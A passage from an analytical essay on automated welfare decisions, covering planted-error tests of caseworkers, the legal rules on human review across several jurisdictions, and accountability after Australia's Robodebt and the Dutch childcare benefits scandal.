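The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental test, because researchers could later tell which scores were wrong. An agency could run such a test on purpose. It would copy closed cases whose facts it had established, remove the names, and add an error to some of the copies, such as a car that belongs to someone else or an old student record. It would then mix the copies with officials' ordinary work.

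Suppose an agency uses 200 test files and plants an error in 50 of them. Officials correct 20 of the 50, a correction rate of 40%. They also wrongly change 6 of the 150 error-free files, or 4%. With only 50 planted errors, the 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 26% to 54%. With 200 planted errors, the margin would be about 7 points.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Some should be visible in the file, such as a driver's licence number that belongs to someone with a different date of birth. Others should be discoverable only by asking a question, so the agency needs someone to play the applicant or the vehicle authority. The test should include people the system wrongly approved as well as people it wrongly refused. Planted errors should be rare, because officials who find a mistake in every fourth file will start checking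 more carefully than usual.

The agency should then ask officials what happened in the cases they got wrong. One may have missed the car, another may have seen it but found no button to remove it, and a third may have been afraid to pay. Training could help the first, but the second needs different software and the third needs protection from punishment. In the original version of Rosa's case, Daniel would have failed the test even though he believed her.

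Test files must never affect a real person's benefit. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a randomised trial with wrong scores ethically unfeasible in child protection because it could leave a child in danger. Deliberately adding false car records to live benefit claims would also be hard to defend.

Such tests measure how well officials correct the errors that the agency thought to plant, so they may miss a fault that nobody has noticed yet. Allegheny's experience shows that comparing right and wrong scores can reveal a lot about how officials work, but not that regular testing would make them better at their jobs. It would be sensible to require results from a trial before an agency relies on human review as a safeguard.

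### Prejudice and bribery

Giving officials discretion also brings back the risk of prejudice and bribery. Before Poland introduced its software, job centre staff used broad legal categories to decide who got help. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, critics said this system was opaque, treatment varied from place to place, and staff favoured people with better skills, who were easier to place in work.

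Evidence about prejudice in overrides is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overruled low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that overrides widened racial gaps. Among children there whose scores called for the mandatory label, investigation rates did not vary clearly with neighbourhood poverty.

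In Sweden, the software recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers shifted places towards people born in Sweden. Rambjer found that this shift lowered employment among Swedish-born jobseekers and did not change it among immigrants. She could not tell whether the caseworkers were prejudiced or were trying to correct the software's imbalance.

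None of these studies measures bribery, although corruption was one of Telangana's reasons for automating. Recorded reasons, second readers and audits are three common safeguards, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Recorded reasons make overrides easier to examine later. Rambjer could separate caseworkers' judgements about job prospects from their other motives only because Sweden's employment service required them to explain some of their departures from the tool. The earlier finding that accountability reduces automation bias also gives some support to the idea that explaining a decision improves it. But a bribed official can invent a reason, and a rule like Telangana's, which requires reasons only for overrides, discourages honest overrides.

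The evidence for having a second person review decisions is weaker. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), some participants said that team decisions, especially in diverse teams, could reduce individual bias, but the paper did not test this. In Allegheny, supervisors had to approve decisions not to investigate a mandatory case, and staff still overruled many mistaken labels, so requiring a second person's approval does not always prevent overrides. Nobody has shown that the supervisors improved those decisions, and they might have discouraged some good ones. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score".

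A second reader would be most useful if she saw the evidence before learning her colleague's decision, because otherwise she might agree with him by default. Bribing two people is also harder than bribing one, particularly if the applicant can't choose or identify the second. Agencies could keep the extra work small by using second readers only for large payments and a random selection of other overrides.

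The strongest case is for audits, especially when cases are randomly assigned to officials. Sweden's booking system assigned them this way, which let Rambjer compare caseworkers fairly. Suppose each official in a welfare office receives 200 randomly assigned files, and the average official overrules the system in 10. If one official overrules it in 30, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. She may be taking bribes, or she may be the only one who phones the vehicle authority. An auditor would need to reopen her cases to find out.

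The auditor should look as closely at officials who never overrule the system as at those who are unusually generous. If an office investigated only the generous ones, everyone else would learn to confirm the system's refusals.

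## What the law requires of human review

Many laws give people special rights when software alone makes a decision about them. Those rights often no longer apply once an official takes part, and many welfare systems include an official, if only to confirm the software's recommendation. A claimant's rights may therefore depend on how much the official did.

| Rule | A person before the decision | A person on request | Power to change the result | Reasons |
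|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | Yes, unless a contract, consent or a law allows full automation | Yes under the contract and consent exceptions, otherwise as the authorising law provides | Implied by the right to contest | Yes, on request |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A trained overseer, but not for each case | No | Overseers must be able to override | Yes, on request |
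| UK data protection law as amended in 2025 | Only for some decisions that use sensitive data | Yes | Implied by the right to contest | Information about the decision |
| UK Social Security Act 1998 | No, but an official is responsible for the computer | Yes, through reconsideration and appeal | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa's data protection law, section 71 | Only for profiling, with exceptions | A chance to respond, in some cases | Not stated | Enough about the logic to respond |
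| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | For higher-impact decisions | Only through existing appeals | Depends on the appeal | Yes |
| ILO Convention 102, Article 70 | No | A right of appeal | Not stated | Not stated |

The fullest protection in the table comes from an ordinary benefits law, which gives claimants the same right to appeal whether a person or a computer made the decision.

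### The EU's rule on fully automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Losing a food benefit would count as such an effect. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it.

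The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most for welfare, because a claimant usually has no contract with the agency and can hardly give free consent when she needs the money. But this exception has the vaguest safeguards. When automation is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation need only contain "suitable measures" to protect people. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among those measures, but a preamble doesn't bind governments the way an article does.

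Much therefore depends on national law. Germany's social security code allows a fully automated decision only if nothing in the case requires an official to handle it. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant provides and the software would not have found. Thandi's payslip is an example of such a fact, but South Africa's appeal rules would have excluded it.

### When a human's part doesn't count

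In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay their debts. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the borrower could not find out how her score was produced, because the agency would not have to tell her and the bank would not know.

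The same reasoning could apply to welfare. If a local office stops payment almost every time a central registry flags a claimant, the flag is in effect the decision. Recipients in Serbia described the Social Card as working in much this way. Serbia is outside the EU, but its data protection law has a similar rule on automated decisions. Applying the ruling to welfare would still extend it, because it concerned a probability score that one company supplied to another. A court might treat a yes-or-no match inside one ministry differently.

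The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act also narrowed the general restriction on solely automated decisions, which now covers only those that use sensitive data, such as health records. After any other solely automated decision, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and allow them to contest the result.

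These rights give an agency a reason to add a clerk to the process, because they don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. The agency's logs could show whether the clerk's involvement was meaningful. Suppose they show that one clerk reviewed 400 flagged cases in an eight-hour day, an average of one every 72 seconds, and confirmed 398 of them without ever opening the vehicle register. It would be hard to call that meaningful involvement, because she could not have known whether the flags were right without checking the register.

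### Explanations and trade secrets

The Court of Justice ruled on explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. When she asked how the check had worked, the credit company cited trade secrets.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough, but a mathematical formula would not. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh her interest against the company's.

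This is close to what Mariam needed in Jordan, where the National Aid Fund would not disclose how much weight it gave to an old car. If the ruling had applied there, she could have asked whether her family would have kept its payments without the car. It would also have ruled out Telangana's answer that a company had rights over the software. But the ruling concerns the information people can demand about decisions covered by Article 22, so an agency could again argue that a clerk had made the decision.

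### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them. It would also let an organisation treat full automation as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made the decision.

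EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that this would make automated decisions easier to justify. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities also want to keep the prohibition in principle and have the contract rule clarified.

The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, first dropped the amendment from an early draft. By June 2026 the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contained the contract change again, though it appears to restore the wording of a right. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament is expected to settle its own in February, and that the two will then negotiate. The present Article 22 applies until they agree on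 a new one.

The dispute matters less for welfare claimants, because the contract change mainly concerns lenders, insurers and other businesses. Welfare agencies need the exception for decisions authorised by law, which already exists and which the proposal keeps. The change of wording might not matter much either, because in *SCHUFA Holding* the court already read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Claimants would gain more from an amendment that guaranteed human review on request under all three exceptions.

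### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Frota attributes this to how such decisions affect people's livelihoods, how much people depend on the benefits and how hard it is to contest a result.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

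Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the agency to explain the system's role in an adverse decision and the main elements of that decision. This goes further than the GDPR, because a claimant can demand the explanation even if an official took the final decision.

But a claimant cannot use any of these articles to demand a new decision. If her benefit has stopped, she could complain to a regulator that the oversight was poor, but she would still need another law to get her money back. An agency could also formally meet much of Article 14 even if its staff seldom overrode decisions. Polish job centre staff, for example, had the power to change a jobseeker's profile but seldom used it.

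The Act may also fail to cover the systems that cause harm. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a program that compares names and flags any pair above a hand-set threshold might fall outside it, even though it can cut off a family's food as easily as a machine-learning model can. It is less clear whether a regression formula such as a proxy means test counts as AI. Frota calls correct classification "the first act of accountability", but a correct classification can also release an agency from its obligations under the AI Act.

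The high-risk duties are not yet in force. Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on new dates on 7 May 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the AI part of the package was complete by 29 June. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties for uses such as benefit eligibility now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help many people before then. The Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already used comply.

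### Secret risk scores and the SyRI ruling

Some systems only select people for investigation. The Dutch government used one called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which combined up to 17 government databases to estimate who might be committing benefit fraud or similar offences. It scored residents of low-income neighbourhoods. According to Frota, the government did not tell them they were being scored or give them a way to object.

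In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. As a result, the court could not check how the system worked, and residents could not defend themselves against scores they didn't know about. The government did not appeal.

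The ruling is narrower than many accounts suggest. The court objected to the law's lack of transparency and safeguards, so a more transparent law with better safeguards might have survived. The court did not decide whether SyRI's reports were automated decisions under Article 22, because it could settle the case without doing so. It also did not reopen any benefit decisions. A court can strike down a whole scheme under Article 8, which no caseworker could do, but someone who had lost money because of an investigation would still have had to appeal separately.

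The UK, which is also bound by the Convention, continues to use risk scores that the public knows little about. Its Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments, which staff then review. As of September 2025, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, listed nine automated tools in welfare administration on its register and rated six as having low transparency, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. The department's analysis of the advances model found disparities by age, nationality, reported illness and whether the claimant was in a couple.

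Staff review makes it harder to argue that these decisions are solely automated, so a challenge would more likely rely on equality law, human rights law or the duty to give reasons, none of which requires the claimant to prove that the official did nothing.

### Benefits law in the UK

The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Counsel argues, plausibly, that a fully automated process with little oversight might breach this requirement. But the Act does not specify how closely the official must supervise the computer, and one person could be responsible for a computer that makes millions of decisions. A minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the department's automations had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours, or about four and a half minutes per claim. This suggests that many of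 the automations handle small steps rather than whole decisions.

The Act mainly protects claimants after the department has made a decision. A claimant can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can hear new evidence about her circumstances at the time of the decision and replace the decision with its own. Benefits regulations also entitle her to a written explanation of any decision she can appeal. She doesn't have to show that a computer was involved to use these rights, so the department can't avoid them by adding a clerk to the process.

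### South Africa and Canada

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act has a narrower rule than the GDPR. Section 71 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that is meant to build a profile of a person, including traits such as her creditworthiness, reliability, health or conduct. A single check of whether she owns a car may not qualify. The rule also exempts decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that protects people's interests. For some contract decisions, section 71 requires the organisation to let people respond and to tell them enough about the logic to do so. It doesn't set out the same minimum for decisions under benefits law.

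Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, requires federal departments to rate each system at one of four impact levels before using it. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are hard to reverse or permanent. Departments must also explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

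The rating largely determines whether a human reviews a claimant's case. An official might rate the loss of a monthly food payment as moderate because the department can repay the money later, but the effect on a family with no food at home is harder to reverse. The directive is also an internal government policy rather than a statute, so claimants generally can't enforce it directly in court. It does not cover the provinces, which run most social assistance.

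### The international right of appeal

The International Labour Organization's Convention 102 of 1952 sets minimum standards for social security. Under Article 70, claimants must have a right of appeal if they are refused a benefit or dispute its quality or amount. Frota argues that opaque models erode this right because people cannot appeal effectively against a calculation hidden from them.

The article doesn't specify whether an appeal must admit new evidence, how quickly it must end or whether a person must decide it. An appeal that only reran the same check would defeat its purpose, but the article doesn't explicitly forbid one. The treaty binds only countries that have ratified it, and they can choose which of its nine branches to accept. These include old-age, family and unemployment benefits, but not general poverty relief. The ILO supervises countries mainly by examining their reports,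 so a claimant whose food benefit has stopped cannot take her case to the ILO to win back her payments.

### One stopped benefit under three laws

Suppose Marta receives a monthly food benefit. Software wrongly matches her to a car owner with the same name and year of birth and recommends stopping the payments. A clerk clicks "confirm" without opening the vehicle record. Marta gets a letter stating that she no longer qualifies.

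In an EU country, she could first ask the agency for her data, which it must normally provide within a month. The data should include the car falsely linked to her. She could then demand that the agency correct the link and tell everyone it had sent the record to. While the agency checked, the GDPR would let her ask it to stop using the disputed entry, unless a legal exception applied. These rights don't depend on what the clerk did, and they would probably be enough to clear her record.

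She would also have a good argument under Article 22, because the clerk added nothing to the match. If she won that argument, the agency might reply that national law allowed it to automate the decision, and her right to human review would then depend on that law. Data protection law wouldn't set the amount of her benefit or require the agency to resume it. She would need to appeal under the country's benefits law for that, with the corrected record as her evidence.

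In the UK, assuming that the Social Security Act covered the benefit, Marta could avoid the argument about the clerk. She would ask for reconsideration and, if that failed, appeal to the tribunal with evidence that the car was not hers. The tribunal could restore her benefit from the day it stopped. This is the clearest win of the three, though she might wait months for it. Data protection law could help her find out about the car sooner, but her case wouldn't depend on it.

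South Africa's section 71 would probably not help Marta. The agency could argue that a clerk made the decision and that a car check isn't a profile. She would do better under the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, which governs official decisions generally. It requires an agency to give people notice and a reasonable chance to respond before it makes a decision that harms them, and Marta got neither. She could also request written reasons, which the agency would have 90 days to provide.

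If the benefit's appeal process barred new evidence, as in the grant case, Marta might have to go to court. A judge could set the decision aside, but would normally send it back to the agency to decide again, and would replace it only in exceptional cases. Marta would probably need a lawyer, and winning would usually get her a second decision rather than a restored payment.

In the UK and South Africa, Marta's best route is a law that says little or nothing about automation. A government that wants to protect claimants could therefore start with its ordinary appeals process. If an appeal allows new evidence and the person hearing it can change the result, nobody has to argue over whether a click counted as meaningful review. Rules on automated decisions are still useful for finding out what the software did, and for stopping a faulty system before thousands of people have to appeal.

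### Where donor-financed programmes leave a gap

EU funding does not by itself bring an aid programme under the GDPR. The regulation covers organisations established in the EU, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A Jordanian agency that selects Jordanian households for a partly EU-funded programme is therefore not covered.

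Some countries with large donor-financed programmes have similar laws. Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 requires an organisation to notify a person in writing of a fully automated decision that significantly affects her. She can then ask the organisation to reconsider, or to make a new decision that isn't solely automated. As written, this is clearer than the GDPR's treatment of decisions authorised by law, although there could be the same dispute over whether a decision is still solely automated if a clerk clicks to approve it.

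Jordan's data protection law of 2023 lets people correct their data and object to profiling that is excessive or discriminatory, but it doesn't give them a right to have a person decide. Jordan has ratified Convention 102, but only for old-age, employment injury, invalidity and survivors' benefits, so the treaty's right of appeal doesn't cover the Unified Cash Transfer.

Pakistan had even less protection in 2025. Its World Bank-supported Benazir Income Support Programme uses a poverty score to choose recipients from millions of families. The cabinet approved a data protection bill in 2023, but parliament had not passed it by mid-2025, so families had no general statutory right to correct their data or to have a person review their score.

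Courts in both countries can annul unlawful official decisions. But a judge who asked only whether the National Aid Fund had followed its own rules could uphold the decision to stop Mariam's payments without considering whether her family was poor.

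## Who answers when a decision is wrong

A claimant who wins an appeal may get her money back without learning who was responsible for the mistake. An effective override needs someone who answers for the result. In automated welfare, that person is often hard to identify because several organisations each control part of the decision.

### How responsibility scatters

Suppose Rosa, who lost a benefit because of a van she had scrapped, asks everyone involved why it happened.

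| Who | What they control | What they could truthfully tell Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry | The eligibility rule | The rule counts vehicles people own, and you don't own one. |
| The treasury | The budget | We set the total and never see individual cases. |
| The agency | The data and the system's settings | We applied the ministry's rule to the transport ministry's records. |
| The vendor | The software | Our program found the record it was supposed to find. |
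| The clerk | The last click | I had no way to change the record. |

All five answers can be true while Rosa goes without her benefit. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for it.

Thompson argued that officials should be held responsible individually, based on what they did, what they knew and how free they were to act differently. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that blames ministers for things they could not have known and lets them "take responsibility" as a ritual with few consequences for them. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats an official who objected the same as one who lied. Judging officials individually is fairer, but someone has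 to reconstruct what each of them did.

Automation also moves power within an agency. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described this in 2002 using student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials had once decided such cases themselves. Computers first guided them through each case on a screen, and later decided most cases without them. The officials' discretion passed to the lawyers, policy staff and programmers who turned the law into software. A designer who chooses how a means test counts an old car affects thousands of families, but she never meets them, and they usually can't appeal her choice.

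*The Automated Welfare State* reports a similar shift in Ontario, where welfare software displaced caseworkers as the authoritative decision-makers. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, cites research by Adelmant and Raso on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. Universal Credit decisions pass along a chain that includes the tax office and employers, who report what claimants earn. The officials claimants can reach may know little about how a decision was made, and may need someone else in the chain to correct it.

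Those officials can still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the accidents Elish studied, the person nearest an automated system took the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protected the system and its makers. Daniel, the caseworker who clicked "confirm" on Rosa's refusal, is in that position.

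### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme took most caseworkers out of the process, so recipients had to deal with its mistakes themselves. Suppose Liam earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses his job, and claims benefits from January to June. His entitlement depends on what he earns in each fortnight of his claim, which is nothing. But Robodebt averaged his income over the whole year:

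A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Liam correctly received A$500 each fortnight. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would have been entitled to only A$50, so the software calculates that the government overpaid Liam by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills him A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

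Averaging gives the right answer only if a person earns about the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the later Royal Commission into it, explained in Austaxpolicy that students were especially unlikely to earn so steadily, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. According to Carney, the government's own data contradicted the assumption of steady earnings.

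Before Robodebt, the government had also compared tax and benefit records, but staff investigated the differences. Robodebt ended those investigations and sent people to an online system to explain the differences themselves. Disproving a debt could require payslips that were years old. The department had raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and Robodebt raised up to 20,000 a week. At that rate, investigating every debt would have taken about 52 times as much staff time, which helps explain why the scheme promised such large savings.

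### Who was warned

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced the proposal to the Department of Human Services, which ran benefit offices. The Minister for Social Services, whose department was responsible for policy, put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

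Tribunal members gave the clearest warnings, though only about one debt in 2,000 reached them. In about 210 cases they ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, and the government appealed none of these rulings. The tribunal's first level sat in private and did not publish its reasons, whereas an appeal would have led to a public hearing. The Royal Commission found that the government deliberately avoided appeals because a ruling at the higher level could have invalidated the whole scheme. Carney, who writes about these events, was one of the members who ruled against the scheme.

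The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also looked into the scheme in 2017. A senior official misled the investigation, and the Ombudsman's office left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. In 2018 the head of the Department of Human Services raised concerns with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court ruled against it.

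The Royal Commission's July 2023 report described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). It also criticised four oversight bodies, including the tribunal and the Ombudsman, for failing to hinder the scheme. The tribunal's failure differed from the Ombudsman's because the tribunal's members had recognised the scheme's error but had no power to stop it.

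### What the government repaid

Robodebt raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or cancel A$1.751 billion of these debts. *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms* (Recanati, 2024) gives a lower figure of 381,000 people, roughly the number from whom the government had collected money.

Refunds did not make up for the harm. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a settlement that added A$475 million in compensation, or about A$900 each if divided equally among all 526,000 people. Taxpayers, including the people who had received the false debts, bore the scheme's total cost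 in refunds, cancelled debts and settlements, which Carney puts at A$2.4 billion.

### Who has been held to account

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, the new body at first declined to investigate, arguing that the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct and that it could not itself impose sanctions or compensate anyone. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reviewed the referrals and decided that an investigation was in the public interest. All of the investigation's hearings were private, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

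The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials in the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission referred neither of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions to its investigators were not admissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. An inquiry that can compel people to answer may therefore find out what happened but be unable to help convict anyone.

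Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* names the other four, who included Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the Department of Human Services, and Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which strongly criticises the outcome, quotes the sealed chapter's finding that he had failed to ensure that the proposal was lawful and that cabinet was properly informed. The anti-corruption inquiry did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. Morrison said in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that this cleared him of misleading cabinet.

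This is Thompson's problem in practice. An official misled another department, that department advised the minister, and the minister took the proposal to cabinet, so everyone after the first step could say they had relied on someone else. A minister who proposes to collect debts from hundreds of thousands of people could still have a duty to ask for the legal advice. A corruption inquiry is a poor way to enforce that duty, because relying honestly on bad advice isn't corruption.

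The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in government departments, found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total. Penalties for those still employed included fines and demotions, but the commission couldn't penalise people who had already left. In 2017, the government took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the decision not to pursue criminal charges "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

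### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The debts claimed under Robodebt were unlawful from the start, but in the Netherlands, courts approved a similarly harsh practice for years. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked their costs afterwards. If a parent couldn't prove she had paid her full share, or some paperwork was missing, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit.

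Suppose Amira's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers €8,000 of it. She can prove she paid the nursery €9,500. A proportionate rule would entitle her to 95% of the benefit, or €7,600, so she would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing practice, she would owe €8,000. A caseworker who believed she had made an honest mistake couldn't reduce the debt, because the authority held that the law required full repayment. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

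Recanati gives the software too much of the blame by writing that an algorithm introduced in 2012 wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. A risk model selected applications for closer checks, and the Dutch data protection authority later found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. But officials investigated the families, and the repayment rule turned small faults into ruinous debts. Other families got into trouble without the model selecting them.

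*Systemic risks of algorithms in social welfare* (2025), a study of Dutch social security, supports this wider view. It treats algorithmic risks as something that technology and several organisations produce together, and that no organisation can manage alone.

The tax authority also received an internal warning in March 2017, when one of its senior lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. A parliamentary inquiry that year called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. This collective resignation came close to the ritual Thompson described, because it didn't distinguish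 those who had ignored the warnings from those who never received them.

Dutch courts began to allow proportionate repayment, and hardship provisions passed in 2020 let the tax authority depart from the standard result when it was grossly unfair. For someone like Amira, that is the missing power to override. The government also offered each wronged parent at least €30,000. The flat sum spared parents from proving every loss, but many then waited years for a decision on losses above that amount. If officials had been able to apply a hardship clause from the start, much of the compensation would have been unnecessary.

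### What a remedy makes someone do

Naming an accountable official for each system gives claimants and journalists someone to question, but it could also create a new moral crumple zone, in which a middle manager who can't switch off the software takes the blame for people above her. To avoid this, the official needs the power to suspend the system and enough staff to investigate complaints.

If an official had to sign the decision to deploy a system, there would be a record before anything went wrong. The official would attach the legal advice, state how the agency had tested the system and on what data, and name who can stop it. For Robodebt, someone would have had to sign a statement that averaging income was enough to prove a debt. The official could still lie or be misled by a colleague, but the attached advice would show later readers who knew what.

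The signature should also expire when the law changes. Until April 2022, Australian law required the cancellation of unemployment payments for certain breaches. An amendment then let officials decide whether to cancel, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. Carney cites the Ombudsman's finding that the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after it recognised the problem. If the department had needed a new signature after the amendment, someone would have had to compare the software with the new law.

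Contracts determine whether reviewers can see how a system works. Telangana refused to release its matching software because the vendor had rights over it, and Recanati reports that Serbia's labour ministry repeatedly denied freedom of information requests about the Social Card. Carney thinks governments should refuse to buy welfare software they can't open to scrutiny, even if building their own costs more. For systems already in use, he would give governments reasonable time to renegotiate the contract or replace the software.

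A contract could require the vendor to give reviewers the logs for a disputed case and let independent experts test the code. Such terms wouldn't end secrecy, because secrecy doesn't come only from vendors. The Australian government itself developed the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which sorts unemployed people into levels of support, and its workings are secret. Robodebt's key calculation was a simple division, and the government, not a vendor, concealed it.

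Charging compensation to the agency would change its incentives. Suppose it costs A$100 to investigate a difference between two records, and a false debt does A$1,000 of harm. If the treasury pays the compensation, the agency saves A$100 every time it skips the investigation. If the agency pays, investigating is cheaper whenever more than 10% of the unchecked debts would be false:

A$100 ÷ A$1,000 = 10%

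The money would have to come from the agency's administrative budget, because taking it from benefits would make other claimants pay. An outside body should decide the claims, since the agency would have a new reason to reject them. Fines are a weaker version of the same idea. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, but that money moved from one part of the state to another, and parents received none of it.

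Personal sanctions are the only remedy that directly affects the responsible official. They could also add to the fear of blame that makes caseworkers reluctant to overturn refusals. Sanctions should therefore apply to lying, hiding legal advice or continuing a practice after a clear warning, and not to honest mistakes in individual cases. Even then they are hard to impose. Dutch prosecutors declined in 2021 to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the state has immunity. Australia could at least impose disciplinary penalties on former officials, for example by reducing a termination payment.

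### Carney's test of the Australian reforms

Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, says Australia's government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Carney tests the resulting reforms by imagining a new scheme that is legal but otherwise has all of Robodebt's features. He asks whether people would discover how it worked, whether they could get a review, whether one successful review would help everyone else, and whether the government would then fix the problem.

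People might not discover how an automated system worked. From 10 December 2026, privacy law requires agencies to disclose when they use automation for significant decisions, but not to explain how it works. The government also rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, which means it could again keep the details secret in those documents.

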